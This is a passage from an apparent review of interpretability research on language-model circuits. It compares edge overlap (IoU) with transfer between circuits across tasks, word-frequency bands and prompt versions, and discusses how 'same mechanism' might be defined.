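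The 96 edges that the two circuits share could be important. After the researchers removed the first IOI circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing between two names. The remaining model included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges, and the second circuit on its own was 100% accurate. So either the second circuit needs some of the shared edges, or edges outside both circuits interfere with it. The first explanation would mean that the two circuits have a common core despite an IoU of only 0.04.

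Repeated searches also suggest that IOI circuits share a core set of edges. Twenty circuits that the researchers found with the penalty had 11 edges in common, while twenty random sets of edges of the same size as the circuits would almost certainly have none. A circuit with only these 11 edges gave the right answer on over 90% of prompts. The researchers then found a path of three edges, from the input through the first MLP block and head (10,7) to the output, that gave the right answer on 86.7%.

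The head in this three-edge circuit receives information only through its values. Its query and key inputs are zero, so it can't attend selectively to one name. It probably relies on one name occurring twice in the prompt and the other once. That would differ from the usual account of IOI, in which heads find the right name and attend to it. High accuracy on a choice between two names is therefore weak evidence that a circuit works the way the full model does.

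The paper also argues that not even these three edges are indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. When the researchers barred circuits from using any of the three, they found no good circuit for IOI as a whole, but they found circuits for the ABBA and BABA name orders separately. However, when every prompt has the same name order, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could pass that test without detecting which name is repeated.

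Stricter requirements make the circuits more alike. With Edge Pruning, the lowest IoU between IOI circuits was 0.06 when they only had to get the answer right, and 0.34 when they had to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens. The figures for the docstring task were 0.11 and 0.34. The paper suggests that matching all the probabilities brings in edges unrelated to the task. The stricter circuits were larger, which is consistent with this, but the lenient test may also accept circuits that reach the right answer in ways the model doesn't.

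*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. It treats a circuit's output as approximately the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must have nearly the same output:

$$\binom{E}{s} > \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

Here $E$ is the number of possible edges, $s$ the number in each circuit, $B$ the largest contribution of any edge, $\delta$ the permitted difference in output, and $D$ the number of outputs to match over all the prompts. The left side is very large for a real model, but the right side grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The argument shows only that two circuits match each other. The theorem assumes that they match the full model, so it doesn't establish that many faithful circuits exist.

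### Circuits for rare and common words

When researchers find different circuits for two kinds of prompt, they can rarely be sure that the model used the same mechanism on both. Makou and colleagues chose a task where a shared mechanism seems likely. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The only deliberate difference between conditions was how often the words occurred in the models' training data.

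The researchers divided words into four frequency bands, each with 703 lowercase words and the same distribution of word lengths. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and extracted three circuits per model in each of the five conditions, each from a new set of prompts, for a total of 75 circuits. For each model, they chose one ACDC threshold on the control prompts and used it in every condition, so they couldn't tune it to any band.

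The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band, while Pythia-70m's accuracy ranged from 30% for the rarest words to 67% for the most common. Every circuit in the larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy when only the circuit's edges were left intact. Removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to almost zero.

| Model | Edge IoU, same band | Edge IoU, different bands | Transfer efficiency |
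|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

Two circuits for the same band in Pythia-1.4b have an IoU of only 0.385, so an IoU of 0.366 is not by itself evidence of different mechanisms. For circuits of equal size, these values mean sharing 56% and 54% of edges. The confidence interval for the difference excludes zero in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC selects, but far less than drawing a new sample of prompts does.

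### Whether the differing edges do different work

The last column of the table shows whether the edges specific to a band also help on other words. If $\Delta_{b \to b'}$ is the gain in accuracy on band $b'$ when Makou and colleagues add the edges specific to band $b$ to those common to all five conditions, transfer efficiency is

$$\text{TE}(b) = \frac{\text{average of } \Delta_{b \to b'} \text{ over the other conditions}}{\Delta_{b \to b}}$$

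The measured values are 81% to 97%, on a scale where 0% means that the edges help only in their own band and 100% means that they help as much on other words as on the words they came from.

About nine in ten of these edges appeared in only one of the three extractions for their condition, yet in Pythia-1.4b they raised accuracy from about 0.12 to 0.88. The same number of random edges added only 0.01. Edges common to at least three of the five conditions could replace them. In the four larger models, including those edges closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the edges common to all conditions and a full circuit. Since different sets of edges can complete the same core, ACDC may pick one set on one run and another on the next, as with the paths through B and D in the toy model.

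The core contains most of the heads expected to copy a repeated sequence. Some attend to the previous word. Others, called induction heads, use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. The edges specific to one band more often involve heads that attend to the beginning of the text or spread their attention widely.

Makou and colleagues also tested the models without using the circuits. In an interchange intervention, they took the residual-stream vector at the last token of one prompt and inserted it while the model was running on another prompt. If the model then gave the answer to the first prompt, the vector carried that answer in a usable form. In the four larger models, this worked at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The success rates for swaps between bands and within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

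The interchange results are less informative about the mechanism than they look, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m. By then the model has mostly determined its answer, so a swap would succeed even between two different computations if both wrote the answer in the same form.

### A control with two known rules

A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is only useful if it can detect a difference when there is one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of each prompt determined whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the last word, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different answers.

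Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling the attention heads after the first layer disrupted copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This established, before the researchers extracted any circuits, that the two rules used different components. They then extracted circuits from these six models with the same method as before.

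| Measure | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Edge IoU | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy on new prompts | nearly unchanged | 0.577 |

The accuracy of 0.577 was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, since the test compared only the two rules' answers. Transfer efficiency between rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The IoU of 0.211 was only slightly above the 0.141 expected from the circuits' sizes alone.

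The low IoU between rules is easier to interpret next to the overlap from repeated extraction, which serves as the upper reference value. In the small models, the IoU was 0.211 between the two rules and 0.789 between repeated extractions. In Pythia-1.4b, it was 0.366 between frequency bands and 0.385 between repeated extractions. Although 0.211 is not very far below 0.366, only the two rules produced a large drop from the reference value.

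The control shows that the method can detect two mechanisms when they share almost no components, but not that it would detect a partial difference, such as one extra step for rare words in an otherwise shared computation. Real language models may well have such differences.

### The agreement task

To see whether the pattern was specific to copying, Makou and colleagues repeated part of the study with a subject–verb agreement task. The model had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Three frequency bands had enough suitable nouns of matching length.

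Circuits from different bands had IoUs of 0.54 to 0.84, compared with 0.59 to 0.91 for repeated extractions from the same band. In Pythia-410m, the overlap was higher between bands than within them (0.69 against 0.63). Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%. The five conditions included a control and a band without matched lengths. Edges found in at least three of the five recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

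A circuit's accuracy was at most 1.9 percentage points higher on its own band than on other bands, and the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-410m. Even there, it was no longer significant when the researchers inserted zeros or averages instead of corrupted activations. But those interventions left so little of the models' performance that they could have hidden a real difference, and the results did not differ significantly between interventions when the researchers compared them directly. The researchers did not repeat the interchange interventions on this task.

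### Whether the evidence supports a single mechanism

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from circuits that perform well but have low edge overlap. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* calls its circuits distinct mechanisms for the same task, while Makou and colleagues describe theirs as one mechanism. The one-mechanism reading is better supported for the copying task, because the circuits worked on each other's prompts, the core included the expected copying heads, and the control showed that transfer can fail. Some of Makou and colleagues' other results fit this reading less well.

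Circuits for rarer words transferred better than circuits for common ones, by 5 to 20 percentage points across the five models. In Pythia-70m, the full model is much better at copying common words, so any circuit would tend to score higher on them. The larger models are about equally accurate in every frequency band, so a more likely reason there is that the rare-word circuits are larger. They also tended to contain more of the common-word circuits' edges than the other way round.

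This pattern could come from a single mechanism that needs more supporting edges when words are rare, or from a shared mechanism plus a second one for rare words. The asymmetry was mostly reversed on the agreement task, which makes a general mechanism for rare words unlikely but doesn't rule out one that helps only with copying.

Transfer efficiency averages over the other bands, so a large gain on easy prompts can offset a small gain on hard ones. A value of 97% is therefore compatible with edges that transfer well in one direction and poorly in the other. EAP-IG circuits of equal size had an own-band advantage of at most 4.6 percentage points, but this figure also comes from averages over the other bands.

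The small advantage that edges had on their own band is also hard to dismiss. When Makou and colleagues inserted corrupted activations, it was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and statistically significant in every model. They regard it as a product of the ablation because it vanished when they inserted zeros, but in the three largest models inserting zeros also removed nearly all of the edges' benefit. When they inserted averages, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, although not statistically significant.

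The final answer also emerged later for rare words than for common ones, by about 6% of the model's depth in Pythia-70m and 29% in Pythia-1.4b. The researchers measured this by converting the residual stream into output probabilities after each layer. The same mechanism may take more layers to reach a confident answer for rare words, or the models may do extra processing that the circuit comparison missed.

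The experiment could miss some differences between the bands. ACDC kept or deleted each edge at all token positions together, so a circuit could transfer even if the two bands used the same edge at different positions. The distribution of attribution over positions did differ slightly more between bands than between repeated extractions. The researchers did not examine features inside components, and the two bands could use different features in the same MLP block. Their test of own-band advantage would also often miss effects below 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The results support a common copying mechanism at the level of heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, but they do not show that the models process rare and common words identically.

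### Combining repeated extractions

A researcher can reduce the variation between extractions by combining several of them. Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions for each kind of prompt, keeping the edges that appear in most of them. If an edge has probability p of being in any one circuit, and the extractions are independent, the probability that it appears in at least two of three is

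$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

An edge with a probability of 0.9 would be kept by the vote 97% of the time, and one with a probability of 0.1 only 3% of the time. Voting therefore keeps stable edges more reliably and removes most accidental ones. An edge with a probability of 0.5 still has an even chance, so the combined circuit remains uncertain near the cut-off.

Combining extractions raised accuracy by about five percentage points in the frequency study but barely changed transfer efficiency. It can take a lot of compute, since extracting the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours. For models with at least a billion parameters, the researchers recommend five extractions, because three were not always enough to measure small differences in overlap reliably.

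Voting works less well when a model has interchangeable paths. If ACDC finds the path through B twice and the path through D once, the combined circuit keeps B and omits D. With three alternative paths, each might appear only once, so voting would drop them all and leave a circuit that doesn't work. Requiring an edge to appear every time makes this worse. In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy. The combined circuit therefore needs its own test of faithfulness, and publishing how often each edge appeared would preserve information about the alternatives.

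A comparison of two single prompts has no dataset to resample, but a researcher could instead repeat each extraction with different corrupted prompts, or with different names in the same sentence if the names shouldn't matter. Changing names or wording alters the prompt itself, so some of the variation could come from the model rather than the method. Repeating the extraction on the same prompt avoids this but measures only part of the uncertainty, and a deterministic method would return the same circuit each time.

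## Whether overlap predicts transfer

Calculating the IoU of two extracted circuits takes almost no computing time, while testing whether they transfer means running the model again. If overlap predicted transfer well, researchers could often skip the transfer test. Two studies measured both overlap and transfer on the same pairs of circuits. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks, and Rai and colleagues compared those for different versions of one task.

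### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues started with six tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, naming a capital's country, naming a word's category, and choosing "she" or "he" after sentences such as "The nurse said that". If none of these circuits worked on another's task, there would be no successful transfer to predict, so they added three tasks that they expected to resemble the others. Two were new forms of the greater-than task, one with a price range and one with a sequence of rising numbers. The third reversed the capitals task, so the model had to complete "Albania, whose capital" with "Tirana".

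The smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85% on each task was run on the other eight tasks, and each score was divided by the score of the target task's own circuit. Nine tasks make 36 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions gives 72 transfer scores.

| Pairs of tasks | Node IoU | Edge IoU | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than variants | 0.6 or more | about 0.4 | high both ways |
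| Capital to country, country to capital | high | about 0.4 | high both ways |
| Word category, capital to country | 0.58 | low | 0.61 one way, 0.2 the other |
| Most other pairs | 0.25 or more | 0.05–0.15 | near zero |

Transfer had a correlation of 0.86 with node IoU and 0.83 with edge IoU. In a linear regression, node IoU accounted for 74% of the variation in transfer and edge IoU for 70%. Using both still gave 74%, so edge IoU added almost nothing.

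Hanna and colleagues advise against using moderate overlap to predict transfer. The word-category circuit worked much better on the capitals task than the capitals circuit did on the word-category task. Two of the greater-than circuits had a node IoU of 0.64, similar to that pair's, but each worked well on the other's task.

Circuit size probably explains much of the asymmetry, but the metrics may also have contributed. Hanna and colleagues measured the capitals task by logit difference and the category task by probability difference. A circuit that restores half of a logit difference can restore much less than half of the corresponding probability difference.

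### Why the correlation can be high anyway

A correlation across all pairs mainly reflects the contrast between unrelated tasks and closely related ones. Suppose 60 of the 72 directions had a node IoU of 0.3 and no transfer. The other 12 all had a node IoU of 0.6, but transfer was 0.9 in six of them and 0.3 in the other six. The correlation would be 0.88, slightly higher than the one Hanna and colleagues found. A researcher could use IoU to separate the 60 directions from the 12, but not to tell which of the 12 would transfer well.

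The correlation also depends on which tasks the researcher includes. Without the 60 unrelated directions, every IoU in this invented example would be the same, so the correlation would be undefined. A correlation of 0.86 across a mixture of related and unrelated tasks therefore doesn't measure how well IoU predicts transfer between two wordings of one task.

IoU has a second limitation, which more data would not remove. It is the same in both directions, so any prediction of transfer based on it must be too. For the capitals and word-category circuits, the best single prediction is about 0.4, which is off by about 0.2 in each direction.

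One circuit can contain more of another than the other contains of it, so Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit transfers better when it contains more of the target task's circuit. This measure correctly identified the word-category circuit as one that covers many others, but it overestimated the similarity between some pairs of tasks, including word categories and greater-than.

A few missing parts can matter a lot, even when comparing circuits for the same task. Hanna and colleagues took the IOI circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand and found the smallest plain EAP circuit that included at least 90% of its nodes. This EAP circuit had a faithfulness of zero, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than had a faithfulness of 51%.

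### Versions of the same task

Rai and colleagues made 32 versions of four tasks: seven of IOI, 17 of questions about which object is in a box, five of addition and three of continuing a repeated sequence. They compared only versions that differed in one respect, such as the number of names, the order of the words, or whether the people were called "Mary" and "John" or "Person X" and "Person Y". They used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to extract each circuit, keeping the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 new prompts.

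They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out tasks that a model performed poorly, which gave 136 pairs. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target version's own circuit by more than the noise floor, which is how much resampling the test prompts could change a score. For each pair, they used the larger of the two versions' noise floors.

| Task | Transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
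|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |
| Median edge IoU | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The median overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways and pairs that transferred only one way. It was lower for pairs that failed in both directions, but there were only seven such pairs. For comparison, circuits found on two halves of the prompts for a single version had an IoU of 0.58, and random circuits of the same size had an IoU of 0.026. Some pairs of different versions had IoUs above 0.8, so 0.58 can't be the upper reference value for every task.

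Overlap did not explain the differences between tasks either. All nine pairs of repeated-sequence circuits transferred both ways, with average IoUs of 0.50 to 0.61 depending on the model. The pairs of box circuits overlapped about as much, but most transferred only one way. Box questions account for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

Two pairs of addition circuits show that low overlap does not always mean poor transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuits for addition written in symbols ("10 + 50 =") and in words had an IoU of only 0.35. The symbol circuit had a faithfulness of 1.00 on the word prompts, and the word circuit had a faithfulness of 0.90 on the symbol prompts, compared with 0.93 for the symbol circuit itself. The circuits for adding two and three numbers had an IoU of 0.36 and did equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different frequency bands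 in Makou and colleagues' copying task also transferred well, with an IoU of about 0.37.

### The seven pairs that failed both ways

Rai and colleagues regard transfer failing in both directions as their strongest evidence that the mechanisms differ. The table gives the faithfulness of the transferred circuit, then that of the target version's own circuit.

| Model and versions | Edge IoU | First circuit on second version | Second circuit on first version |
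|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI with names / letters | 0.30 | 0.56 / 0.83 | 0.60 / 0.73 |
| Llama, IOI with names / letters | 0.38 | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.79 / 0.90 |
| Qwen, IOI with names / letters | 0.39 | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.66 / 0.93 |
| Llama, IOI with three people / an added sentence | 0.47 | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.73 / 0.98 |
| Llama, first / eighth box | 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 0.97 |
| Qwen, third / eighth box | 0.46 | 0.39 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 1.08 |
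| Qwen, fourth / eighth box | 0.48 | 0.63 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.98 |

Every pair with an edge IoU above 0.48 transferred in at least one direction. High overlap was therefore informative about transfer in this data, though the addition circuits show that low overlap did not imply failure.

"Failure" here means a detectable loss, which can be small. Qwen's circuit for the eighth box failed on the fourth box even though its faithfulness there was 0.92. It also failed on the third box, with a faithfulness of 0.96, because the third box's own circuit had 1.08. If the aim is to match the full model, which has a faithfulness of 1, the transferred circuit was closer. These two pairs are weaker evidence for different mechanisms than the change from names to letters, which caused losses in both directions in all three models.

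### Position in a list

The box questions allow a more gradual comparison. Every prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes, and the versions differ only in which box the question is about. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits for neighbouring positions had edge IoUs of 0.60 to 0.76, and the overlap fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 between the first and eighth positions.

Transfer from the first-position circuit also fell, but less steadily.

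| Position in the question | First-position circuit | Position's own circuit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

(Rai and colleagues' main text gives 0.93 as the first-position circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full results give 0.80.)

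The first-position circuit works moderately well up to the seventh position, then fails badly on the eighth. IoU falls steadily and does not predict this drop. The drop may occur because the model treats the last item in a list differently, for instance by using its closeness to the question. If that required only a few additional edges, the IoU would change little.

In the other direction, the eighth-position circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first position, higher than the first-position circuit's own score. So the pair with the lowest overlap in the series transferred in one direction, while two pairs with slightly higher overlap (third and eighth, fourth and eighth) failed in both.

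### What one-way transfer may mean

Rai and colleagues give two explanations for one-way transfer, inclusion and partial overlap. IOI with two or three people seems to fit inclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the three-person circuit had a faithfulness of 0.98 on two-person prompts, but the two-person circuit had only 0.57 on three-person prompts. To track three people, a model may use everything it needs for two, plus something extra.

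The edge sets can't confirm this. Because all of Rai and colleagues' circuits for a given model have the same number of edges, containment is the same in both directions. These two circuits have an IoU of about 0.5, so about a third of the two-person circuit's edges are missing from the three-person circuit. Those edges could be unnecessary, or the three-person circuit could compute the answer in another way.

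Running only the shared edges on two-person prompts would help to distinguish these possibilities. If those edges are enough, the three-person circuit probably includes the two-person mechanism. If not, the three-person circuit must be using some of its other edges.

Bertolazzi and colleagues ran this kind of test on their two circuits for detecting arithmetic mistakes. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuits had an IoU of only 0.20, but the 49 shared edges alone were over 70% faithful. In a version of the model specialised for mathematics, the circuits shared only 20 edges, which were less faithful than the shared edges in any other model tested. In every model, a circuit combining the edges of both was at least 97% faithful on both kinds of mistake, but this could be true even if it contained two separate mechanisms.

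A third explanation for one-way transfer is circuit size. Differences in edge count can't explain Rai and colleagues' results, but a top-5% circuit for a simple prompt can still include edges that aren't needed for that prompt, and some of these may help with another task.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* studied circuits for ten language and arithmetic tasks. One task was to spell out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for this task, made of the top 2.5% of edges, also worked reasonably well on the calculation. In Qwen3-8B, circuits for converting expressions between symbols and words transferred less well to other tasks when the researchers kept only enough edges to exceed 85% faithfulness. The researchers suggest that the larger circuits contained edges that the conversion did not need.

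One-way transfer can also occur if one extraction was simply less successful than the other. Suppose that two versions use exactly the same mechanism, and that circuit $i$ has a faithfulness of $f_i$ on both versions while circuit $j$ has a faithfulness of $f_j$ on both. The losses from transfer are then

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f_j - f_i, \qquad \Delta_{j \to i} = f_i - f_j$$

The difference in one direction is the negative of the difference in the other, so transfer can fail in at most one direction. If the difference is larger than the noise floor, the pair counts as one-way transfer even though the mechanism is the same.

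Qwen's circuit for lists of three boxes comes close to this situation. Its faithfulness was 0.41 on its own prompts and between 0.40 and 0.47 on lists of four to eight boxes. The circuits for other list lengths all scored at least 0.82 on three-box prompts. All six pairs that include the three-box circuit therefore count as one-way transfer, but the simplest explanation is that this circuit is poor.

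The extraction method can also affect the result, as with the additions of two and three numbers described earlier. The one-way pattern appeared in circuits that Rai and colleagues extracted from clusters of prompts. When they extracted separate circuits for two-number and three-number additions, the two-number circuit had a faithfulness of 0.90 on three-number additions, the same as the three-number circuit.

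For these reasons, the 86 one-way results are weak evidence that the model used different mechanisms. Repeating the extractions would show which results are stable. The pairs also aren't independent, because each version appears in several of them.

### Whether weighting by attribution would help

Neither study tested whether weighted overlap predicts transfer better than IoU. Hanna and colleagues proposed weighted edit distance for this purpose but did not try it. Lei and colleagues found that weighted distance correlated with interference between logical templates, but they measured the effects of training the model, not whether one circuit could do another's task.

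When Rai and colleagues grouped prompts by circuit, cosine similarity between the original attribution scores produced less distinct clusters than Jaccard distance between edge sets. This is slight evidence against assuming that weights help, but it is not a direct test, because distinct clusters need not correspond to successful transfer.

A weighted measure would be more useful if it also differed by direction. One option is the share of the target prompt's attribution that falls on edges in the transferred circuit:

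$$w_{i \to j} = \frac{\sum_{e \in C_i} |s_j(e)|}{\sum_{e} |s_j(e)|}$$

where $C_i$ is the circuit from prompt $i$ and $s_j(e)$ is the score of edge e on prompt $j$. In the toy example, P's edges carry 38 of the 50 points of attribution in Q, or 0.76, while Q's edges carry 19 of the 20 points in P, or 0.95. The measure correctly predicts that Q will transfer better to prompt 1 than P will to prompt 2, which IoU could not do.

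Weighted overlap would still depend on the quality of the scores. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits of about 250 edges with one based on activation patching. The plain EAP circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful, probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block. Weighting would reveal this problem only if the scores gave that edge enough weight.

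*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* also suggests that a few important edges may support several tasks, in which case counting all edges equally would understate their role. In its experiments, transfer varied more clearly between tasks than IoU did. That is a reason to test weighted measures, but the study did not measure how well either weighted or unweighted overlap predicted transfer.

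### How far the two experiments can be compared

Hanna et al. and Rai et al. agree that moderate overlap predicts transfer poorly, but their numbers are not directly comparable because the studies differ in several ways.

| | Hanna and colleagues | Rai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Prompts compared | different tasks, some closely related | versions of the same task |
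| Circuit size | smallest with 85% faithfulness | top 5% of edges |
| Overlap | node and edge IoU | edge IoU |
| Transfer | transferred score divided by own score | own score minus transferred score, judged against noise |

Overlap was generally higher in Rai and colleagues' study, where an edge IoU of 0.4 was low, than in Hanna and colleagues' study, where it was high. This is partly because versions of one task are more alike than different tasks, but the circuits also differed in size. The top 5% of GPT-2 small's edges is about 1,625 edges, whereas Hanna and colleagues used circuits of 200 to 300 edges for the three tasks they added. Li and Subramani found that size also affects removal tests. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's circuit mostly did similar damage to other tasks when the circuit contained at least 5% of the nodes, but at 1% the addition circuit was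 specific to addition in most models.

The two studies also set different standards for successful transfer. Hanna and colleagues described the word-category circuit as highly faithful on the capitals task, where it scored 0.61. If we divide each transferred score in the table of two-way failures by the score of the target version's own circuit, 12 of the 14 results are above 0.61. Most of the transfers that Rai and colleagues classed as failures would therefore have looked successful in the earlier study.

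Results from GPT-2 small may not carry over to larger models either. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that larger models spread attribution over more equivalent paths, which would lower edge IoU while leaving node IoU high. Rai and colleagues didn't find a consistent drop in edge IoU. Between IOI circuits for names and letters, it was 0.30 in GPT-2 small and almost 0.40 in the larger models, but for repeated sequences it was higher in GPT-2 small. However, Rai and colleagues kept a fixed percentage of edges, while Feldhus and colleagues kept a fixed number, which is a much smaller share of a larger model. Testing the explanation would require measuring node overlap, edge overlap and transfer in each model at several circuit sizes.

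## What result could count as the same mechanism

A model can use the same attention head on two prompts but send it different information each time. It can also follow the same steps on both prompts with different components. Whether these cases count as the same mechanism depends on the definition. Researchers may mean that the model used the same components, that it used the same components with the same information, or that it followed the same algorithm, whatever components it used.

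### Parts, information and algorithms

A strict definition treats location as part of the mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes two explanations of a network's behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. In small networks that had learned exclusive or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), the researchers found many circuits that reproduced the output perfectly, and several valid interpretations of any one circuit. If a network has several equally good circuits for one task, the circuits found on two prompts can have different parts even though the model did nothing differently.

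Matching circuits part by part makes more sense within one model than between models. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 2 to do the same job after retraining. Within one model, head 2 has the same weights on both prompts. For circuits in different models, Trott suggests comparing what they do, when they develop during training, which layers they occupy, how their parts connect, and what their weights are. He puts what they do first, for instance whether disabling each circuit changes behaviour similarly.

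A definition that includes information is stricter than one based on parts alone. Head (9,9) in GPT-2 small would only partly match between the two name orders in IOI under the stricter definition, because Franco and colleagues found that different signals direct its attention in each order.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define sameness by algorithm, but the algorithm doesn't have to be written down. They consider two interpretations equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they alter components outside each model's circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged, and compare the activations of the original and altered models. If two models use the same algorithm, each model's activations should be closer to those of its own altered version than to those of the other model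 only about half the time. The score, called congruity, is then near 1. If each model is always closer to its own altered version, congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva checked the method on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The average congruity was 0.43 among the four that sort the numbers and 0.01 between those four and the two that count. Sun and Toneva also compared two tasks within GPT-2, predicting the next token and identifying parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 for tokens in general and significantly higher for closing brackets and final punctuation. Readers therefore need reference values to interpret a congruity score, as much as they do for an IoU.

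They tie every interpretation to a chosen level of detail because they found that equivalence is poorly defined without one. At a coarse enough level, "read the question and answer it" describes what the model does on every prompt.

Matching outputs can't establish a shared algorithm either. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a small network with feedback and a chain without feedback that give identical responses after a fixed delay. Tests that only set the input and read the output at that delay could not tell them apart, however many were run. Recording one internal unit as well could distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

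The right definition of "same mechanism" depends on what the researcher wants to do. An engineer who plans to disable a head needs to know whether the model's output depends on that head for both prompts. An engineer who plans to remove a particular signal needs to know whether both prompts share it. For a general description of how the model solves a problem, a shared algorithm may be enough.

### Published cut-offs

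Researchers have used several numerical thresholds to judge whether circuits match or whether a claim about a circuit holds. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) compares circuits for different measures of how useful data is. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) proposes a rule for when evidence from circuits is reliable enough to give to a regulator.

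| Study | Cut-off or reading | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pandere and colleagues | IoU above 0.6 is high, below 0.3 is low | set before the analysis |
| *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* | edge IoUs below 0.56 indicate distinct circuits | comparison with identical circuits |
| Feldhus and colleagues | sharing about half or more of the components indicates a common trunk | comparison with two halves of one task's data |
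| Rai and colleagues | transfer fails if the loss exceeds the noise floor | resampling of test prompts |
| He and colleagues | a set of components carries a variable if swapping it works more than 90% or 95% of the time | two thresholds compared |
| Mahale | a claim is reliable if at least 95%, 90% or 80% of defensible analyses support it | error rates a regulator might tolerate |

The 0.56 in the table is an upper bound on the overlaps the researchers observed, not a limit they derived. Two circuits of 250 edges with an IoU of 0.56 share 72% of their edges, which could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. Feldhus and colleagues interpreted a similar degree of overlap between components as evidence of a common trunk. Nodes overlap more easily than edges, but the two studies also chose different standards of comparison, and almost any pair of circuits looks distinct when the standard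 is a perfect match.

Mahale's rule concerns agreement between analyses instead of overlap. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems, and Mahale argues that such documentation is worth little if a second competent analyst would reach a different conclusion. If $\pi^*$ is the share of analyses that support the most common claim, the evidence passes at tolerance $\alpha$ when

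$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Mahale tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by varying seven choices, including the ablation method and the metric, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the behaviour was spread. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that early layers were responsible. The next, from 28%, was that late layers were. The evidence therefore failed at all three tolerances, though Mahale studied only one model and one task.

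### Why no single IoU works

No IoU can serve as a general cut-off for the same mechanism, because circuits for different tasks can overlap more than circuits extracted twice for the same task. Li and Subramani found an average node IoU of 0.56 between different tasks, while Makou and colleagues found an edge IoU of 0.385 between repeated extractions in Pythia-1.4b. A cut-off of 0.5 would count the different tasks, but not the repeated extractions, as sharing a mechanism.

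A separate cut-off for edges would not solve the problem. In Rai and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, two addition circuits with an edge IoU of 0.35 transferred both ways, while two IOI circuits failed to transfer either way despite a higher IoU of 0.38. Circuit size and extraction method were the same for both pairs.

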